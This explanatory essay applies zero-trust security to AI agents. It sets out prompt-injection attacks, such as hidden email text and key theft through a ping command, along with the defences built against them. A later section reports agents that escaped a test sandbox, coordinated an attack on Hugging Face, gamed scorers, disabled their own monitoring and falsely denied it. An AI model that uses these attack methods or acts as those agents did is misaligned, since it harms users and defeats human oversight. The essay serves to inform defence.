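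A smaller experiment could run alongside it. Testers would get the same foothold, time limit and target in a random sample of networks from both groups. If they reach the target in 80% of ordinary networks and 40% of those with gateways, 23 networks in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If the testers do much worse against the gateways while both groups have the same number of disasters, the gateways would be sound, but the wholesaler would still have little reason to buy them, because real attackers would be getting in too rarely or doing their damage by other routes.

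## How does the assumption apply to AI agents inside an organisation?

The access rules described so far govern people and programs that do one fixed job. An AI agent differs from both because it acts on someone's behalf, such as by reading files, sending email or running commands, and works out for itself which steps a task needs. If the furniture wholesaler gives Ines an agent that reads her inbox, looks up customers and drafts replies, and the agent signs in as Ines, it can open everything she can.

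The agent makes the wholesaler's alerts much less useful. The alert on Ines's account went off at 100 customer records a day, but an agent might read 400 to answer one question about late deliveries. The wholesaler therefore has to raise the limit, and a thief who controls the agent can then copy far more unnoticed. Alerts may also come too late, because an agent with a database connection and a route to the internet can read a table and send it out before controls tuned to people react, as Silverlock explains in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare.

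Agents also tend to inherit all their user's permissions, including those the task doesn't need. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026), a design paper from Google, calls this "ambient authority". Ines's spare permissions do little harm while she has no reason to use them, but her agent may use any permission that the text it reads leads it to use.

Some of the text an AI agent reads may come from an attacker. In a prompt injection, the agent obeys instructions in that text instead of treating it as data. A supplier's email might contain a line in white type telling the agent to forward a month of customer correspondence to an outside address. If the agent obeys, the attacker has a foothold without malware, a stolen password or an employee clicking on anything.

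David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the NCSC from December 2025, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so nothing in the model firmly separates the two. Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, which let attackers run database commands by typing them into a web form. Programmers fixed it by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately. David C thinks prompt injection may never have such a fix, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them.

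*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, analyses eleven real attacks on agents. In one, instructions hidden in a code file caused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys on a developer's machine and put them into the address of a `ping` command, which checks whether another computer is reachable. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. Claude Code asked for permission before running many commands that could send data out, but it could run `ping` without asking.

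Training models to resist such text helps, but not enough. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, cite Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, against attackers who adapt to it. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the last figure would be 99%, so some of the tested situations must be much harder to attack than others. Newer models may do better, but an attacker can send a hundred emails for almost nothing.

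Assume breach is less of a worst-case assumption for agents than for laptops, because anyone can write to an agent that reads strangers' email and keep trying until something works. At the wholesaler, the assumption that an attacker was inside was false on nearly every day, but a hijacked agent is a fairly ordinary forecast for a firm that attackers bother to target.

### Google's Beyond Zero

Google's earlier design, BeyondCorp, checks the user's identity and the state of their device before granting access to an application. Valente and Zalewski argue that access to a whole application is now too broad. In their model, the system decides whether to allow each action on each resource, such as reading one document. The same rules apply whether the request comes through a web page or directly from another program.

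Before any request arrives, AI software turns personnel records, project assignments and past activity into short facts that the system can look up quickly, such as which customers someone is handling or how sensitive a document is. There is too little time to work these out during a live check.

When a person or an agent makes a request, fixed rules set a minimum level of security, which Valente and Zalewski call the floor. Above this floor, an AI reasoning engine assesses whether the action makes sense for this user and this data. It handles live requests in a fast mode and studies series of actions in a slow mode, which might detect, for instance, someone opening 500% more files than their colleagues. The engine can allow the request, refuse it or issue a challenge.

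In a challenge, the user has to provide more evidence, for example by touching a security key, taking a selfie to prove they are at the machine, or getting a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system moves to containment, which removes some or all of the user's access. Some containments end when the user passes a challenge, but others end only after the security team has investigated, perhaps by interviewing the user and their manager.

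The paper's main example is SalesGenie, an internal agent that is allowed to read sales reports. It tries to open a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive. BeyondCorp allows the request because the agent and the person who prompted it both have valid certificates from an authorised machine and permission to read sales reports.

Under Beyond Zero, the system also considers that this person handles only financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open things unrelated to that work. The document has the highest confidentiality label, and usually only the strategy and finance teams open it. A policy requires a matching work assignment for anything with that label, and this person has none. The system therefore issues two challenges, which require the person to confirm that they meant the agent to make this request and the team that owns the document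 to approve it. In the example, the person fails to clear the challenges, a slower analysis of their recent activity finishes, and the system contains the person.

The two challenges work against different attackers. If a hostile email hijacked the agent, its user will presumably say they never asked for the document. If the user is the thief, they will confirm the request, so the document's owners have to stop it.

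The example doesn't quite show that the wholesaler or anyone else needs an AI engine. Rose and colleagues already wanted systems to grant access to one resource at a time with the fewest privileges needed, and a plain rule limiting SalesGenie to the sales reports would have refused the request at once. Even in the new design, a fixed rule about work assignments triggers the challenges. The AI mainly labels the document and keeps track of who is working on what. That is valuable in a company with millions of documents, where nobody could do it by hand, but it is different from judging what a user intends.

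### Trusting the reasoning engine

Critics object that an AI engine that decides on access joins the trusted computing base, the parts of a system whose failure defeats its security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a language model in this role as "unpredictably probabilistic". Nobody can write down exactly what it will allow, so nobody can prove that it enforces the policy. InfoQ's *Beyond Zero*, a news report on the paper, quotes a commenter named stogot who called non-deterministic access controls "a terrible idea". Hostile text may also fool the engine just as it fools the agent. The engine reads records of the agent's prompts and plans, so text written to hijack SalesGenie could reach the engine too and describe the theft as routine work.

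Valente and Zalewski don't discuss the objection in these terms. Their nearest answer is the floor of fixed rules, which apply whatever the engine concludes and which people can check in advance. If the engine only adds restrictions, an attacker who fools it gains nothing that the fixed rules forbid, and the company is left with ordinary zero trust. They also want challenges whose results a fixed rule can verify, such as a touch on a security key.

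But parts of their plan also let the engine remove restrictions. They expect a mature system to let users skip the security key when their behaviour looks normal, and they describe permissions that grow as well as shrink with the task. An attacker who fools the engine could therefore avoid the security key or gain wider permissions. The fixed checks also rely on labels that AI software produced. If the software mistakes a strategy document for a sales report, the rule about highly confidential data never applies to it. A company could address both problems by having people label its most sensitive data, and by letting the engine question or refuse requests but never waive a fixed check.

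Google hasn't published figures on how well any of this works. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026), both Google executives, report in *Going Beyond Zero* that early internal prototypes and deployments have improved the detection of access abuse, among other things. InfoQ warns that smaller security teams will have trouble with false alarms, auditing and cost, and quotes Kane Narraway, a security manager at Canva, who called the paper "aspirational".

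### Making the agent's powers smaller

Silverlock also calls for a decision on every action, but its preferred approach is to leave less to decide. The agent gets credentials that cover one task and expire when it ends, and its permissions can shrink during the task but never grow.

In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. At the start it can also open a case with the processor's support desk. The system closes the routes to the processor and the support desk before it lets the agent read the report. One of the ledgers contains a planted note telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, and the system refuses because that route is closed. The summary can't carry the history either, because it has a fixed format of status and totals with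 no free text.

The company lost nothing even though the agent obeyed the attacker. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states the principle that protections must work even if the model is compromised, just as an operating system should stay secure when its user falls for a phishing email. David C passes on a simple version from an online discussion. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Ines's agent would lose access to the customer list while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger has no access to it.

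Silverlock's example rests on reasoning about the design rather than on tests, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network controls it calls for. Researchers have tested several similar designs, mostly with AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated settings such as banking and office work. Testers plant hostile instructions in the material the agent reads.

CaMeL, a design from Google and ETH Zurich, keeps outside text from influencing the agent's plan. A model turns the user's request into a list of steps, and ordinary software carries them out, tracking where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL finished 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which AI companies usually charge.

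FIDES labels data by how trustworthy and how secret it is, and checks the labels before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a test in which the researchers marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack uses. This makes the experiment clean, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Narisetty and colleagues say that in the deployed version, data that someone forgot to label counts as trusted. They give no headline figure for how much FIDES reduces the agent's usefulness.

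Progent checks every action against written rules about which tools the agent may use and how. Its developers reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company LaunchSafe builds agent security tools, ran their own test on 24 of the tasks with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and repeated it three times.

| Kind of task | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Progent | Tasks finished, no defence | Tasks finished, Progent |
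|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

On average, Progent stopped five attacks in six, but the agent finished 40% fewer tasks. In banking, the agent finished no fewer tasks with Progent. In office work, the undefended agent ignored every planted instruction, so Progent had no successful attacks to prevent, and the agent finished half as many tasks with it. A stronger model might have followed some of those instructions, since the small model tested mostly answered the user's question and stopped. Progent also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task.

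Tests like these can overstate how well a defence works, because the attacks existed before it did. When attackers designed attacks against twelve earlier defences, they beat most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had been reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Those defences worked by training the model or filtering its input. Narisetty and colleagues tried the same with Progent, which uses a language model to write its rules. They disguised the malicious action as a routine step so that this model would permit it. Attack success fell to 2.6%, but the milder wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, so a better attack might still work.

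*AgentDyn* (2026) tested ten defences, including CaMeL and Progent, on tasks that change as the agent works. The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, for example when a step involved a one-time password sent by email, which made them much less useful.

Such designs are weakest when outside text is supposed to determine what the agent does. If Ines wants every meeting request in her inbox added to her calendar, a stranger's email has to be able to change her calendar. The usual answer is to ask Ines to approve each change, but she may end up approving them without reading. The designs also restrict only the agent's actions, so a poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary that Ines then acts on.

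### Official guidance on identity and permissions

Governments have started to extend zero trust to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with CISA, the NSA and the British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber agencies, gives the example of an agent that handles purchasing. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took each action.

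The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys rather than having it share someone else's. If Ines's agent had its own account, the wholesaler could let it look up customers but not export the list, distinguish its actions from hers in the logs, and switch it off without locking her out. The agencies also want short-lived credentials and a central check on every request, which is stricter than the NIST standard. In another of their scenarios, an attacker exploits a stored approval to reach customer accounts.

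System designers, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, and agents should not be able to change the logs. The agencies also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy. This is open to the same objection as Google's reasoning engine unless fixed rules back it up.

NIST is still gathering opinions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly ask questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from February. They ask how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need, and what can limit the damage after a prompt injection has succeeded. They propose applying the zero trust standard and existing sign-in standards to agents inside companies, and leaving agents from untrusted outsiders for later. NIST received more than 600 formal responses,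 according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference talk on 10 November about next steps.

Silverlock partly answers the question about least privilege. People write a template for each type of task, and the system uses records of past runs to suggest permissions to remove or add. A person must approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked like a normal need. In Silverlock's view, no one can yet build a complete solution for agents that several people share. For example, if an agent uses payroll data to answer Tomasz in a group channel and Ines then asks it a question, it might reveal data that only Tomasz is allowed to see.

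### Where the limits are worth their cost

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out a payroll agent that reads nothing from outside the company and can only draft changes for a person to approve. Under David C's test, which is closer to proportionate defence, a company should reduce the risk of prompt injection and its impact. If it can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

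Suppose, with invented figures, that the wholesaler's invoice agent receives 20 hostile invoices a year, and each one that succeeds costs $2,000. At the banking rates, Progent would cut the yearly loss from $7,600 to $760. If the agent handles 5,000 invoices a year and each costs five cents to process, 15 times as many model calls would add about $3,500 a year, which is less than the $6,840 saved.

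But the office results suggest that Progent isn't worth using for an agent that manages calendars. Over 10,000 requests a year, it would leave 2,780 more unfinished. At three minutes each, staff would spend 139 hours doing them by hand, at a cost of about $5,600 at $40 an hour, to prevent attacks that never succeeded in the test. The rates could be quite different for a stronger model and a determined attacker, and a single attack that emptied Ines's mailbox might cost more than $5,600.

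Many limits take effort only once, so the wholesaler doesn't need good estimates to justify them. It can give the agent its own account, remove tools the agent never uses, and block it from sending anything to addresses outside the company. With that block, an agent that answers staff questions about stock probably needs nothing more. Ines's agent is harder to limit because it reads strangers' email, can open the customer list, and is supposed to help her write to people outside. The wholesaler could let it draft replies that Ines sends herself and look up only the customer who wrote in. A reasoning engine like Google's makes sense only for an organisation with so many agents and documents that nobody could write such rules by hand.

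In payroll, the agent could prepare changes to bank details as long as a person still confirms each one by telephone. A hijacked agent could then waste a few minutes of that person's time, but it couldn't redirect anyone's salary.

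## What if the AI model itself is the attacker inside?

A hijacked agent does harm because it read something an outsider wrote. The furniture wholesaler can largely prevent this in payroll by giving the agent only internal records. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers or users did not intend, would be just as dangerous there, because its unwanted aims come from training. Limiting the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads doesn't help either, since that author isn't hostile.

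Applying assume breach to an AI model means deploying it as if it might be misaligned and limiting what it could do if it were. Some AI safety researchers design deployments this way. The wholesaler's telephone check on bank details already provides some of this protection, since it catches a false change whether a thief or the model made it.

Whether the premise is realistic depends on the kind of misalignment. A model might break rules to finish its assigned task, or it might have a lasting aim of its own and hide it from the people in charge. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence of rule-breaking but weak evidence of hidden aims.

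### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), mainly covers 7 to 13 July.

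OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly alone in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). Each had to break into a program through one specified flaw, but this was unintentionally impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving one another messages in a service the sandboxes shared. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

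By then the agents already had a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They found it within four hours, according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by the Redwood member of the team. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got each answer, and they hoped to find out at Hugging Face how it worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents got their answers, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

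The sandboxes were a perimeter in the old sense, with an opening for agents to install software, much as the wholesaler's firewall had openings for its suppliers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and the security alert that led to the full investigation to 19 July, 68 days later. One team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. Staff rebuilt the shared service, which happened to wipe the messages. As in the game FlipIt, the reset took effort but didn't last long, and by 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

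### What the incidents show about intent

The agents' written reasoning shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. One noted this, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data because it would have been manipulative. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did so.

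METR found much less evidence of hostility towards people. The agents put great effort into misleading the automatic scorer and avoiding automated security checks, but they rarely reasoned about deceiving humans. They were trying to get a passing score, and many also helped other agents even though this somewhat hurt their own tasks. This is clear evidence that the agents knowingly broke rules, but not that they had a long-term plan against OpenAI.

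The investigation could easily have missed such a plan. Its agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR also couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to these limits and to OpenAI's right to redact non-public information, and one argued against calling the report independent. METR says OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

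OpenAI blames four patterns: reward hacking (getting a good score in a way nobody intended), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Its figures support the point about persistence well. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. METR did not check OpenAI's account. The account is convenient for the company, since better training and tests could fix all four problems, but nothing METR found contradicts it.

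If OpenAI is right, one of the easiest precautions is to let an agent give up. The wholesaler can tell its invoice agent to report any invoice it can't match and make sure nobody counts this as a failure, though this would do little against a model with a hidden aim.

OpenAI has since published other cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under a new disclosure framework in September. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) followed in October with cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

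Two cases from October are harder to interpret. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes an agent that switched off automatic alerts to the security team while repairing a system, because it applied an earlier instruction not to send messages that had been given for a different job. Another agent was moving a program and removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user it hadn't. OpenAI suggested this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. Excess zeal could explain why an agent removed a monitor, but it is a poorer explanation of the false denial, though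 models also make false statements about their work by mistake.

Other companies' models break rules too. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke its rules. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI treats its measured cheating rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cases.

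The newest figures on how often AI agents cheat vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report cheating rates in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A careless human colleague might do the same, so we can infer little about an agent's motives from how often it cheats.

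Even the lowest rate matters to a firm that uses agents every day. If each task carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks. The real figure for the wholesaler could be much lower, because Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent could cheat, and many office tasks offer no such opportunity. But a company with thousands of agent tasks a month can reasonably expect an agent to break a rule, much as the manufacturer with 10,000 accounts could expect an attacker to gain a foothold. It is still a worst-case assumption that the agent is secretly working against the company.

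Rule-breaking may lead to something worse, though. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the same concern. However, CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that many of the most alarming examples of lying and blackmail come from experiments in which researchers gave a model conflicting instructions or threatened to shut it down. That caution applies less to the July attack, which nobody staged, although OpenAI had asked the agents to hack something and had reduced their safeguards.

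### Where the comparison with a human intruder breaks down

Zero trust assumes that the attacker's skill is limited, but an AI insider may be more skilled than the people guarding against it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted route in and whose design had passed a security review. AISI tested three models on it, and the two newest solved it. Their cyber safeguards were switched off, so a public version might refuse to try. But a wholesaler's part-time administrator is unlikely to build a stronger network than one that passed a security review.

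Greater skill helps an insider more against some defences than others. A gateway is a complicated program and may contain flaws that only a very good hacker would find. But phoning Tomasz's colleague to ask whether her bank account has changed takes a minute, however capable the system that proposed the change. The wholesaler is therefore safest where checking the work is much easier than doing it, which is true of bank details but not of 10,000 lines of new software.

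**The AI monitor may be a similar model with the same faults.** METR had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. Even at a million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about 33 years, so METR had to rely on AI. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had carried out about 5% of the activity under investigation.

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was malicious. When METR had another copy of the model look again, it suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem. METR didn't catch the model lying, but wasn't confident that it would have caught a lie.

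A guard from a different company should help, though perhaps less than hoped. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognising a rule and then breaking it. AISI also used a model as its monitor, but checked it against cases of cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how many it missed. Any firm with an AI guard could do the same, at least for known kinds of cheating.

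Human guards also share faults with human thieves. Banks therefore require two signatures, because two people seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time.

**Copies of one model may fail together.** Suppose the wholesaler has three AI reviewers, and each misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same harmful action one time in a thousand. If they are copies that always make the same mistakes, all three miss one in ten, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. Lamport's guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the participants be traitors, so it doesn't help when every copy fails at once, just as it didn't help when one password hash worked on every PC.

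The July agents fell between these extremes. METR examined 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined the attack. Yet a few agents refused or vetoed parts of the plan, so copies don't always act alike. The 1,200 agents that used the board were at most about 6% of those OpenAI had launched, and the rest may never have found it.

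Agents also influenced one another, which is a separate problem from having the same training. OpenAI describes one that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The message board worked like an old office network, where messages were trusted because they came from inside. Anyone could post under any name, and at least 19 agents noticed this weakness and began signing their messages cryptographically, though METR found one that seemed to accept a signature without checking it. A company can apply zero trust here almost unchanged, by giving each agent its own identity and treating messages from other agents like messages from strangers.

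**The insider may have written the systems that contain it.** Ken Thompson warned in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984) that people can't fully trust code they didn't write. If the wholesaler's agent maintains the policy engine, the agent is part of the trusted computing base, and the limits the engine enforces are only as reliable as the agent. A human intruder would have to break into the engine to gain the same position.

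The two agents that weakened their monitoring in October were doing routine programming work. According to The Korea Times, OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. These agents did not need to attack the monitoring system, because their ordinary work already gave them the power to change it.

Records have the same weakness. METR's copy of the message board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's systems. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out. The State Department's 2023 log was better evidence because the intruders apparently couldn't change it.

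The wholesaler can keep the agent away from the access rules, the logs and the telephone check, and have a person or an outside supplier maintain them. AI companies can't do this as easily, because their agents do much of the programming, and the security tools are programs too.

### Whether to assume it now

One of the investigators, writing personally in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last one. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. People who want companies to assume misalignment now can argue that containment takes years to build, so a firm that waits for a serious failure will start too late. They can also cite AISI's warning, reported by The Decoder, that even if the rate of cheating stays constant, the consequences could grow with capability, because more capable models could find methods that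 do more harm and are harder to detect.

As a forecast, this position has the weakness that Herley found in security advice, because no result counts against it. A model that misbehaves in a test counts as misaligned, and one that behaves well may have recognised the test. The position is much easier to test as a planning question. The wholesaler can give a tester everything its agent has, including its account, its tools and the code it maintains, and see whether the tester can redirect a salary.

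Better evidence about motives would also help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with outside researchers, to learn what drove the behaviour and how training produced it. If those investigations kept finding that agents were only trying to pass a test, the case for treating every model as a hidden enemy would be weaker.

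Some may reasonably consider the assumption disproportionate for today's models. The July attack came mostly from an internal model that OpenAI had not meant to release. The model was running with reduced safeguards on a hacking test full of impossible tasks. One LessWrong commenter thought the test was a significant cause and wanted researchers to retire it. None of those conditions apply to an agent that answers questions about furniture stock, and the limits it needs to guard against ordinary mistakes and hostile emails may be enough.

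In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer a different priority, societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. For the wholesaler, resilience might mean tested backups and a way to pay staff when the computers are down, which would be useful whoever or whatever caused the damage.

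Putting resilience first is close to assume breach, since both plan for a failure that has already happened, but a firm that puts resilience first spends less on confining each model and more on recovery. That is probably right for the wholesaler's stock agent, but recovery can't undo the theft of a customer list or a death.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks both approaches fail against a mind much more capable than ours. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that people can't inspect such a system's output and tell whether acting on it will turn out well. If so, checks that are easier than the work itself aren't available for the most important decisions. The AI is safe but useless if nobody acts on its output, and if people do act on it, the AI affects the world through them.

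Yudkowsky had earlier tested a simpler version by playing an AI, confined to a text conversation, against people who were sure they wouldn't let it out. He won three of the five games and never published the transcripts. Games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but these are a reason to doubt that a determined guard is enough to contain an AI.

METR never saw the July agents find a general way to fool the scorer, which was their main aim. This isn't evidence against Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns far more capable systems, but it does show a difficulty, because the claim doesn't specify the level of ability at which containment stops working. Yudkowsky would reply that people may discover that level only by passing it, and he concludes that nobody should build such a system. A firm that accepts this argument has no reason to stop confining its present agents, but it shouldn't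 expect the same methods to work indefinitely.

### Keeping the insider's skill within bounds

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

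The agreement was not presented as a defence against an insider. That connection is an inference from zero trust's unstated assumption that the attacker's skill is limited. Criminals are limited by their time, money and talent, but those limits don't apply to AI models, which their developers keep improving. An agreement like this one would deliberately limit the models' skill and require companies to show that their safeguards are good enough before the models improve further.

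It would work only if companies measured the relevant skill. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also argued that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results.

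Kaplan's last objection is a particular problem for containment. OpenAI traced part of the July cheating to reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under a perplexity limit while training a model to be better at hacking and more inclined to cheat. A limit based on what models can do to a well-defended network, as in AISI's test, would be closer to what defenders need to know.
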